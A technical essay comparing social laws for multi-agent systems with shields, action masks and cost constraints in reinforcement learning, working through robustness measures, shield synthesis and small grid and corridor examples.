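# Shields, action masks and training constraints as social laws for learning agents

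## Social laws and the learners they are meant to govern

A social law is a rule that a designer sets in advance to keep agents in a shared environment from getting in each other's way. It forbids certain actions in certain states, and the usual example is "keep to the right". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot or a simulated car. The idea took shape around 1990, when people wrote the behaviour of such agents by hand. Many agents now learn their behaviour by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and the people who train them use several devices that resemble social laws: shields that block unsafe actions while the system runs, masks that remove actions from an agent's choices, and constraints that the learned behaviour must satisfy.

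### Laws for robots

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea of social laws its standard form in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and, at greater length, in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They had in mind a Stanford project that aimed to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building, programmed by different members of the department. A single programmer could in principle write the behaviour of all the robots and foresee every encounter, but would have to rewrite the whole system each time a robot arrived or left. Alternatively, everyone could program freely, and the robots could negotiate or call on a central controller whenever two paths crossed, but with many robots they might have to negotiate at every step. If every robot follows a social law such as keeping to the right of the path, they avoid head-on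 collisions without a controller or negotiation.

How much such a law slows agents down depends on its design. For robots on a grid of n by n cells, Shoham and Tennenholtz first gave a law under which every robot follows one fixed winding route through all the cells. The robots never collide, but one may have to travel the entire grid to reach a neighbouring cell, which takes on the order of n² steps. Their better law uses a coarse network of one-way lanes, with priorities at the junctions and rules for movement inside each block. The robots must be able to sense their immediate neighbours, and the proof assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps can take up to about three times as long.

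In the general definition, a law is a list of pairs, each consisting of an action and the condition under which the law prohibits it. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a state *focal* if an agent may need to start from it or reach it. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is sure to take it from one to the other, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable, and so makes planning safer, but it leaves the planner fewer actions. For example, a ban on all movement prevents every collision but is not useful, because agents cannot get from one focal state to another.

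Usually more than one law would work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, studied how to choose among useful laws based on minimality and simplicity. Tennenholtz (1998) distinguished a law, which may allow several joint actions, from a convention, which prescribes one for everybody to follow.

Finding a useful law is computationally hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved the problem NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in, which means it is regarded as intractable in general, though they also found restricted cases that are easy. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds because the designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) shows that the problem stays NP-complete for richer laws, whose conditions can refer to what groups of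 agents are able to bring about.

For comparison with learning systems it helps to write a law as a function. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions of agent i. A law gives each agent i, in each state s, a set Lᵢ(s) of allowed actions, with

Lᵢ(s) ⊆ Aᵢ and Lᵢ(s) ≠ ∅.

In terms of the original pairs, Lᵢ(s) contains every action whose prohibiting condition is false in s. The second requirement, called *reasonableness*, is that this set is never empty, so every agent always has an allowed action, even if that action is to stand still.

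Papers ensure reasonableness in different ways. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) requires that a law never leave the system in a state with no next state. Galimullin and Kuijer work agent by agent. If a law forbids an agent every action in some state, they treat the law as not applying to that agent there, so the agent may do anything. This convention suits a logic, but if the law is meant to prevent crashes, it would permit the actions that cause them. A designer of such a law has to make sure instead that no agent ever reaches a state where every action is forbidden. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's framework, a useful law is automatically reasonable, because a plan must name an action for every state, and a law that banned every action in some state would leave no legal plan.

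### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning nobody tells the agent what to do. At each time step it observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy so as to collect more reward over time. The usual measure is the *return*,

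r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Since the agent starts out ignorant of how the environment responds, it has to *explore*, that is, to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

With several agents the standard model is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. All agents act at the same time, and their *joint action*, the combination of what each one does, determines the chances of the next state and the reward of every agent. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a very small one. Two agents, blue and orange, stand in a corridor of six cells, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can step left, step right or stay. An agent earns 10 for reaching either end of the corridor and loses 1 if it collides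 with the other. Blue's best course is to walk left twice. With a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and if blue dawdles for one step it is worth 8.1. (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues set the factor to 1, so in their version dawdling costs nothing.)

A programmer who knows the rules of the corridor would never send blue to the right while orange stays put. A learner may well try it, because it finds out by trying that collisions are bad. It receives the penalty only after the crash, which is tolerable in a simulator and expensive with real robots. A larger penalty does not solve the problem. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for two agents that learned independently on four small maps, collisions did not reliably vanish even after training, and on two of the maps the agents avoided each other by giving up on their targets. In two other navigation tasks, each with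 four agents, a stronger learning method had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other during 20,000 training episodes.

Learners also keep changing. Suppose orange moves at random early in training. If blue stays in cell 3, it gets hit one time in three and learns that staying is dangerous. Later orange learns to walk right, towards its own end, and what blue learned is out of date. To any one agent, the environment seems to shift. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it undermines the proofs that single-agent learning settles on a good policy. It also makes it unwise to base safety on what the other agents currently tend to do.

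Whether an action is safe here depends on what both agents do. In the starting position the two agents have nine joint actions, and three are unsafe: blue stays while orange steps left, blue steps right while orange stays, and the two try to swap places. Stepping right causes a collision for blue if orange stays, but is safe if orange steps right too. A list of blue's unsafe actions that ignores what orange does therefore can't describe the danger exactly.

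### Shield, mask, constraint

A *shield* is a component that allows an agent only those actions after which it can still be kept safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Before learning starts, the designer computes the shield from a *safety specification*, a formal statement of what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions at each step (pre-posed shielding), or after the agent and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one (post-posed shielding). It should interfere as little as possible, but it has to look ahead, since a car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake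 long before the edge. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to joint actions. If blue stays and orange steps left, their shield makes both stay and gives orange a small penalty.

An *action mask* is a simpler object, a yes-or-no entry for each action the agent has in the current state. Actions marked "no" get probability zero, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If a policy would step left with probability 0.5, stay with 0.3 and step right with 0.2, masking the step right changes the first two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Masks can also serve purposes unrelated to safety, such as ruling out illegal moves in a chess program. When the actions can be listed, a mask is the natural form for a pre-posed shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents such shields as masks, and for continuous actions such as a steering angle it describes a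 projection, which moves an unsafe action to a safe one. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise passes the shield to the learner as a mask at every step of training.

A *constraint on expected cost* leaves every action available. The designer defines a cost, separate from the reward, and requires a policy's average total cost per episode to stay within a set budget. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, a policy that collides once in ten episodes satisfies the constraint, and so does one that collides ten times in one episode out of a hundred. Safe-learning researchers count this as a change to what the agent optimises, whereas shields and masks change what it can do while it explores. The difference matters most early in training, because a constraint on the finished policy does not by itself stop a half-trained policy from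 exceeding the budget.

### How far the comparison carries

Social laws most closely match masks that a designer fixes before training. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) defines a social law as a transformation of a Markov game into a new one with restrictions on the agents. Such a mask does the same to the game in which a learner trains. In the paper's example, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each earns 1 if it reaches the other's corner and nothing if they collide. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than zero, because the other could run into it. Under a law that permits only clockwise moves, both reach their goals. Fernandez and colleagues also measure how much of its solo reward an agent keeps under a law when outcomes are uncertain. However, they study planners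 that know the game, and mention reinforcement learning only as a future way of doing the calculations.

The clockwise law, written as a mask, leaves each agent only one move in each cell. It protects the agents only if it applies to both. If one moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet in the same cell on the first step. Shoham and Tennenholtz explicitly assumed that all agents obey, and left open how vulnerable their society would be to rogue agents. Masks on individual learners depend on the same assumption whenever the moves allowed to one agent are safe only because the others' moves are restricted.

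A shield over joint actions can allow safe combinations that a law of this form must forbid. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example: two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. A law gives each agent its own set of allowed actions and permits every combination from those sets, so it can keep at most two of the three, by requiring one agent to choose 0 and leaving the other free. If the law treats both agents alike and bans every action that might turn out unsafe, it allows only the combination in which both choose 0. In the corridor, forbidding blue to step right and orange to step left removes all three unsafe joint actions from the starting position, but also two of the six safe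 ones, those in which both agents step the same way.

Shields can also enforce rules that a social law relies on agents to follow. Ågotnes and colleagues list the reasons why agents break rules: some never hear of a rule because a message fails, some benefit from breaking it, and some are malicious or irrational, like a computer virus. Designers can try to make compliance benefit the agents, which is not always possible, or punish violations, which requires detecting them. A post-posed shield needs neither because it stops unsafe actions before they reach the environment, but every agent's actions must pass through it. An operator who runs a whole warehouse can arrange that. It is much harder on a public road with cars from many makers, where compliance is again a problem.

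A shield can also be learned instead of computed by a designer. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that somebody works out the law beforehand, but they also asked whether agents could converge on one through trial and error when nobody knows their makeup in advance. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites recent work that trains shields for several agents where a model or specification is missing or too much work to write. A learned shield has no proof of correctness unless someone supplies one separately, and it can be wrong in rare states where it had little training data.

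## What a social law guarantees when outcomes are uncertain

A robot whose wheels sometimes slip may have no plan that is sure to reach its goal, because any move can land it in the wrong cell. In that case, no law is useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, not even one that would prevent most crashes. Fernandez and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a measurement that compares the reward an agent gets among others who obey the law with the reward it would get alone in the environment.

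In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017) consider agents that each plan as if they were alone, in a setting where every action has a known result. They call a law *robust* if all agents reach their goals whichever solo plans they choose and in whatever order their actions run. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (2025) gives an example on a grid of two columns and three rows. Red wants to get from the north-east corner to the middle cell on the west side, and blue from the south-west corner to the middle cell on the east side. If both cross through the middle row, they collide. Requiring agents to wait until the next cell is free prevents the collision but causes a deadlock. If agents must also move counter-clockwise, any combination of solo plans succeeds. For Karpas and colleagues, the purpose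 of a good law is that agents who follow it need not reason about each other.

### Planning as if alone

Fernandez and colleagues keep that aim but drop the certain outcomes and the fixed goals. Their environment is a Markov game in which each agent collects rewards. Every agent also has a *default policy*, a fixed rule that usually amounts to doing nothing. The *single-agent projection* of agent i is the decision problem that remains when all the others follow their defaults. If d(s) stands for the others' default actions in state s, the chance of moving from s to s′ when agent i takes action a is

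Pᵢ(s, a, s′) = P(s, (a, d(s)), s′).

With only one agent choosing, the projection is a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game, and is much easier to solve. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state, while the projection has five actions. However, the projection keeps the states of the whole game, which include every agent's position, so the number of states still grows quickly with the number of agents.

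The *guaranteed utility* Eᵢ is the expected return of an optimal policy in agent i's projection. The name is misleading, since other agents' movements can keep agent i from earning it. Fernandez and colleagues use it as a benchmark. For 0 < α ≤ 1, a game is *α-robust* if every agent i earns at least α · Eᵢ when all agents follow optimal policies of their own projections. Eᵢ already includes the time an agent loses by slipping when it is alone, so α reflects only the loss caused by the presence of other agents.

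A law that takes actions away from an agent cannot raise Eᵢ, as long as the others' defaults stay the same, but it may raise α. The agent can count on the product of the two. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 10 miles per hour for autonomous cars, which makes traffic very robust but makes everybody late. Suppose that a looser law leaves a car a solo value of 10 with α = 0.7, and the speed limit leaves it a solo value of 4 with α = 1. The looser law then guarantees the car 7, and the speed limit guarantees it 4. Cars with different solo values may also prefer different laws, and Fernandez and colleagues leave that choice to the designer.

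### Finding the worst case

To compute the largest α for a given game, with or without a law, the designer goes through four steps:

1. Solve each agent's projection. This gives the value of every state for agent i and the benchmark Eᵢ.
2. In every state s, collect all the actions that are optimal for agent i in its projection. Call this set Aᵢ*(s).
3. For each agent i, solve a worst-case decision problem. One imaginary controller moves all the agents, may use only actions from the sets Aⱼ*(s), and tries to make agent i's return as low as possible. Call the return that is left Fᵢ.
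4. Take the smallest ratio over all agents, α* = min Fᵢ / Eᵢ.

The two-by-two grid in which two agents swap corners shows why the second step has to collect every optimal action. Blue starts in the north-west and red in the south-east. If red stood still in its corner by default, it would block blue's goal. Both agents therefore begin off the grid, stay there by default, and step on to their corners when they start, as in the experiments of Fernandez and colleagues. Without discounting, each agent earns 1 when alone, so Eᵢ = 1. Once both are on the grid, east and south are equally good first moves for blue in its projection, and north and west are equally good for red. In two of the four combinations, the agents go round the grid in the same direction and both arrive. In the other two, they collide. The controller picks a collision, so Fᵢ = 0 and α* = 0.

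Under the clockwise law, blue can only go east and red can only go west, so the controller has no choices left. Fᵢ and α* are both 1. A counter-clockwise law would work equally well.

Learning agents can have the same problem. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) describe a game with a common reward in which each agent has two individually best actions, but only two of the four combinations are optimal. They conclude that such agents need a mechanism for settling on one solution. The clockwise law is such a mechanism.

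Fernandez and colleagues prove that α* is the highest level at which the game is robust. The game is robust at α* because the controller could also have chosen any solo-optimal policies the agents might pick, so agent i earns at least Fᵢ, which is never less than α* · Eᵢ. No higher level holds, because the agents could do what the controller does. A decision problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that picks a single joint action in each state. Splitting that joint action into its parts gives every agent a policy made up only of actions that are optimal in its own projection. If the agents choose these policies, the worst-off agent earns exactly α* · Eᵢ.

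The proof requires agents to act optimally in every state, including states that never come up in their own projections. In blue's projection, red never leaves its default, so every state with red on the grid has probability zero. A policy could therefore be optimal from the start state and still act badly once red appears. Requiring optimality in every state rules this out. It also means that a solo planner that meets another agent plans as if that agent will follow its default from then on.

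Computers usually find the values in the first step only approximately. If the designer knows lower and upper bounds on them, the second step can keep every action that might be optimal given those bounds. The larger sets of actions may let the controller do more harm. Dividing the resulting Fᵢ by the upper bound on Eᵢ gives a number that may be too low but is never too high.

### Slippery grids

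The experiments use two agents on grids two cells wide and up to about 15 cells long. A move succeeds with probability 1, 0.8 or 0.6, and otherwise takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a collision carries a penalty of 100 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.99. When moves always succeed, α is 1 for two agents that travel in separate lanes, whether in the same or opposite directions, because each has a single best route. α is low for two agents that swap corners, because each has to change rows and can do so in any column. A law that makes both agents move clockwise and change rows only at the far end raises α to 1.

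Once moves can fail, α drops below 1 in all these scenarios, because a law restricts what agents choose but doesn't control where they land. The drop is small when agents travel side by side, with α staying above 0.9 in this version of the grid.

In another version, agents can move fast, at a cost of 1 and with the risk of slipping, or slowly, at a cost of 2 and without risk. Fernandez and colleagues then added a law that everyone must always go slowly. It brings α to 1 in the lane scenarios and, together with the clockwise law, for agents swapping corners. The guaranteed cost is a different matter:

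- If fast moves never slip, the law only makes every trip dearer.
- If they do slip, the law lowers the guaranteed cost for agents in opposite lanes and makes no difference in parallel lanes.
- For agents swapping corners clockwise, it helps on short grids and hurts on long ones. On the long grids α goes up and the agents are still worse off.
- Without the clockwise law it does nothing for the robustness of corner-swapping and simply adds cost.

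Fernandez and colleagues suggest a finer rule, such as slowing down only when another agent is near. *Non-Deterministic Social Laws*, an earlier paper that brought probability into social laws, similarly criticises laws that apply to every possible behaviour, even where the chance of conflict is acceptably small. It proposes laws designed for a family of probability distributions over what the agents are expected to do.

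The definition of α-robustness assumes that all rewards are positive, but these experiments use costs. For an agent whose cost is 5 alone and 100 in the worst case, the formula gives −100 / −5 = 20, and the smallest ratio would then identify the agent whose cost grows by the smallest factor. Fernandez and colleagues remark that one could define a similar notion for costs, but they do not give a definition. Their plots show α between 0 and 1, which fits the inverted ratio, 5 / 100 = 0.05. On that reading, the guarantee is that agent i's cost is at most Eᵢ / α.

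Many learning tasks mix rewards and penalties, like the corridor with its 10 for arriving and −1 for a crash, and neither version of the definition covers them. Shifting all rewards upwards until they are positive would satisfy the definition, but it changes α*. In the two-by-two grid without a law, Eᵢ is 1 and Fᵢ is 0. A bonus totalling 10 in every run raises them to 11 and 10, so α* rises from 0 to about 0.91 although the agents collide exactly as before. α therefore means little unless the rewards have a meaningful zero point, and comparing its values across tasks is risky.

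### Where the guarantee stops

The calculation assumes that the transition probabilities are known, and the results on slipping show how much its answer depends on them. A designer who believes that moves never fail will compute α = 1 for the clockwise law, which is wrong if one move in five fails. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, say that requiring exact probabilities is unrealistic in many settings. They analyse games in which each probability is known only to within an interval, and treat nature as an extra player that picks the values worst for the agents. The same method should work for the worst-case decision problem, though neither paper tries it. The designer would still need to know which outcomes are possible, since He and Parker allow an interval to start at zero only if the transition is impossible.

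The guarantee also assumes that every agent complies, and it includes no figure for a population in which only most do. Ågotnes and colleagues studied which agents, or what proportion of them, must comply for a social law in general to work. On the two-by-two grid, an agent gains nothing by causing a crash, so it has little reason to break the clockwise law. But where fast moves are reliable, an agent can halve its travel cost by breaking the always-slow law.

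Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, propose paying agents to obey a social law. Each agent reports its cost of giving up an action, and an auction selects the law and sets payments so that agents do best by reporting honestly. They assume that every forbidden action costs a given agent the same amount, which would not fit a law that closes both a main road and an unused lane.

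The α-robustness guarantee applies only if each agent obeys the law and follows an optimal policy of its own projection. Agents that learn together adapt to each other and may end up with quite different policies. The framework suits agents that train separately, with the others idle, and meet only when deployed. For these agents, α* can be used to test whether it is safe to put them together. The test requires all the optimal actions, because another agent may break ties differently, but reinforcement learning typically finds only one optimal policy per agent. Fernandez and colleagues suggest recovering the optimal actions from value estimates, which many learning methods already produce.

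Agents that are still learning are further from the assumption, because they explore. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε at every step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Fernandez and colleagues mention that the sets in the second step could also include actions within some margin β of the best, which would cover an agent that has nearly finished learning. But a random action can be arbitrarily bad, so for an exploring agent the sets would have to contain every action the law permits.

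That wider check separates cases with the same α. Two agents in opposite lanes with reliable moves have α = 1 without any law, but only because neither has a reason to leave its lane. A learner that tries a step sideways can run into the oncoming agent. The clockwise law on the two-by-two grid also has α = 1, and an exploring agent there cannot cause a crash because it has only one lawful move in each cell. But if the law also lets agents stand still, and one pauses in its corner, the other runs into it two steps later.

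## How a shield over joint actions is computed

An agent that is still exploring may pick any action it is allowed to take, so a safety guarantee for learning agents has to hold for all of those actions. A shield is designed to give that guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute one for a single agent from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted the method to a centralized shield, a single component that checks the joint action of several agents.

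### Why checking one step ahead fails

Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle. Its state consists of its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the vehicle keeps its speed or changes it by 1, and then d falls by the new speed. The vehicle crashes if d reaches 0 or less.

A simple filter would forbid only actions that cause an immediate crash. At d = 3 and v = 2, it would let the vehicle keep its speed, because that leaves it at d = 1. The vehicle can then slow to speed 1 at best, which takes d to 0, so the filter has no action left to allow. The vehicle needed to brake one step earlier.

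To find the states from which the vehicle can still avoid a crash, the calculation starts with all the states in which it has not crashed and repeatedly deletes those in which every action leads to a crash or to a deleted state. The first round deletes only d = 1, v = 2. In the second round, every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the calculation stops. For example, at d = 3, v = 2, the vehicle can brake to speed 1 and reach d = 2. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which here is every state with d ≥ 1 except d = 1, v = 2.

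The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the vehicle in this region. For each state, the table gives the speeds that the vehicle may choose next:

| Distance | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none (outside the region) |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

Inside the region, the shield and the one-step filter disagree only at distance 3. At that distance, the filter would let a vehicle with speed 1 or 2 choose speed 2, which leads to the one state from which a violation can no longer be avoided.

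Faster vehicles require more rounds of deletion. With a top speed of 3, the first round deletes three states, and the second also deletes d = 3, v = 3, because braking from there leads to d = 1, v = 2. A vehicle with speed v can brake in time if d is greater than v(v − 1)/2. A filter that looked ahead a fixed number of steps would fail for any vehicle that is fast enough, whereas the deletion continues for as many rounds as necessary.

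### From a specification to a game

Real specifications often involve time as well as position. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, the rule for closing it is

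G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". This is a safety specification because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

The computer first translates the specification into an *automaton*, a finite set of states with a rule that determines the next state from the current observation and action. The automaton enters one of these states, the error state, when the specification is violated. For the valve, the other states record how long ago it last switched.

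Another automaton, called the abstraction, models the environment by describing which observations can follow each action. It can be much coarser than the environment. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield received only information about which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and it took two seconds to compute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a team of search-and-rescue robots could get its abstraction from low-resolution satellite images. Such an abstraction may be detailed enough to rule out dangerous moves but too coarse to plan a route, so the robots would still have to learn.

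Next, the computer combines the two automata into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the agents respond with a joint action. The agents lose if the specification automaton reaches its error state. They win if the environment picks an observation that the abstraction excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

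The game for the water tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve is closed for three seconds.

In the game, several agents together form one player whose moves are joint actions. The environment is the opponent, even if nothing in it is hostile. Outcomes count if they are possible, however unlikely they are. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in a southwest wind. A cell just southwest of a building is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east.

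### Computing the winning region

Let F be the set of game states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the agents take joint action a in state s. The computer calculates

W₀ = F,

Wₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₖ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ for at least one joint action a }.

This is the deletion from the braking example, with all possible outcomes of a joint action taken into account. The sets can only shrink, and the game has finitely many states, so at some point a round deletes nothing. The set W that remains is the winning region. In each of its states s, the shield allows the joint actions

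C(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }.

W is a *fixed point*, a set that another round of deletion leaves unchanged. The empty set is also a fixed point, but a useless one. W is the largest fixed point because the calculation starts from all of F and deletes states only when necessary. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation as starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding states from which the environment can force the agents into the set collected so far. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

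Sometimes the calculation deletes every state, and then no shield exists. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example can move one cell closer at any step. Standing still no longer keeps the vehicle safe, since it can't reverse. The first round deletes every state at distance 1, the second every state at distance 2, and so on until none are left. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, for example by accepting a small probability of failure.

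*Probabilistic shields* use the probabilities that the safety game ignores. An action counts as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The number of steps is limited because, in many systems, even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the system runs for ever.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could take the safe action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

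*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) points out that among shields that tolerate no risk, there is always a single most permissive one. It allows every action that at least one valid shield allows. Social laws that restrict each agent separately have no such optimum. In the example where two agents are unsafe only if both choose 1, one law can restrict the first agent to 0 and another can restrict the second to 0, but a law that allowed everything either of them allows would let both choose 1. The designer of a social law therefore has to decide in advance which agent gives way, whereas a shield over joint actions leaves that decision until the agents propose something unsafe.

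### Two agents in a corridor

For the corridor with the blue and orange agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use an abstraction that records only the gap x, which is blue's cell number minus orange's. At the start, blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, so x = −1. If blue stays and orange steps left, the gap becomes 0 and the agents collide. If they swap places, the gap goes from −1 to 1 without being 0, so the specification has to forbid swaps explicitly.

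These agents have no momentum and both can always stay where they are, so every state without a collision is in the winning region, and checking one step ahead would be enough. At the start, the shield allows all six safe joint actions.

When the agents propose a joint action outside this set, the shield has to replace it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues apply the principle of *minimal interference* from the single-agent case, where a shield intervenes only if an action endangers safety. For several agents, they add that the replacement should change as few agents' actions as possible. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to go left, correcting (stay, left) to (stay, stay) follows this rule because it changes only orange's action.

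This rule often allows several choices. Instead of (stay, left), the shield could choose (stay, right). It could also choose (left, left), which changes only blue's action. Counting the changed actions does not determine which agent should yield, so that depends on how the designer breaks ties.

The rule can also produce odd results. If the agents try to swap places, the obvious correction, making both stay, changes two actions. The only safe replacements that change one are (left, left) and (right, right), which make one agent turn round and walk ahead of the other. A designer who would rather stop both agents has to measure interference differently, for example by how far each agent ends up from where it wanted to go.

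### Why the agents stay safe

The proof is by induction. The agents start in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed joint action, because the calculation deleted every state without one. Every allowed joint action leads only to states in W, so the agents never leave W. W contains no unsafe states, so the agents never reach one.

The induction also shows that the shield always allows at least one joint action. This corresponds to the requirement that a social law be reasonable, which the law's designer has to ensure separately. The proof holds however the agents choose, even if they explore at random or change their policies at every step, so the changes in behaviour that destabilise learning do not affect safety.

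Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation while staying consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. They construct an environment in which every outcome the abstraction permits has a positive probability, so an agent that took a blocked action there would risk a violation whatever it did later. A shield that has to be safe in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore block the action, even though that action may be harmless in the actual environment.

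The safety proof depends on four conditions. The first is that the abstraction is *sound*, which means that it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. In the corridor, suppose blue is in cell 1, against the wall, and orange is in cell 2. If both step left, blue cannot move and orange runs into it, although two equal moves would normally leave the gap unchanged. An abstraction that records only the gap has to allow for a blocked move, so the shield must forbid (left, left) whenever orange is immediately to the right of blue, even in the middle of the corridor, where the move is harmless. A designer can avoid this by including the positions in the abstraction, but that makes the game larger.

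The agents must also start inside the winning region. If the vehicle starts at distance 1 with speed 2, no shield can guarantee safety. Outside the region, a designer can specify an emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allow only the least dangerous action, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest. This may reduce the harm, but the safety proof no longer applies.

Third, the shield must know the current state. A vehicle at distance 3 with speed 2 has to brake, but if its sensor reports distance 4, the shield lets it keep its speed. The shield can work out some of what it does not observe directly by remembering earlier observations. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two particles that have momentum. The shield received only their relative positions and worked out their relative speed from how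 those positions changed. The particles committed no violations, even when the learners had no information about speed.

Finally, every joint action must pass through the shield, and the agents must carry it out as approved. The joint action (right, right) is safe in the corridor only because orange gets out of blue's way. If orange's command arrives late, blue walks into orange. A centralized shield therefore needs fast and reliable communication with every agent at every step, which is one reason for splitting it up. It also has to treat any agent it does not control as part of the environment.

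### Safety does not include arrival

A vehicle that never moves satisfies its safety specification. Suppose blue's goal is cell 6 in the corridor and orange's is cell 1. Neither can pass the other, so the shield will keep them safe forever, but neither will arrive. In this respect, the shield guarantees less than a useful social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, which ensures that agents can get from any focal state to any other.

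A *liveness* requirement is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Unlike with a safety requirement, no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, since an agent that has not yet arrived may still do so. Adding a deadline makes it a safety requirement. If a drone must arrive within 30 minutes, for example, it is clear by minute 30 whether it has failed. A shield can enforce such a deadline if the model includes a clock.

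When the goal has no deadline, a shield can at least keep an agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery on the way. If such an agent also keeps trying random actions with some fixed probability, it will eventually reach its goal, under suitable assumptions about the environment. Usually, however, the reward has to lead the agent to its goal, and the shield only restricts how the agent can earn that reward.

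### How large the calculation gets

Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, three have 125 and four have 625. On a map of 10 by 23 cells, one agent can have up to 855 positions relative to another. A third agent raises the number of combinations of relative positions to about 731,000, and a fourth to 625 million. Multiplying by the number of joint actions gives about 21,000 pairs of state and joint action for two agents, 91 million for three and 391 billion for four.

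ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed all the shields they used within two minutes on an ordinary computer, but could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Melcer and colleagues used versions of the same maps, the largest of which was 10 by 23 cells. Their centralized shield for two agents tracked only relative positions, so the same shield worked for all four maps. It took about five minutes to compute and had 71,130 states as output by the software. Their shield for the particles with momentum had 170,348 states.

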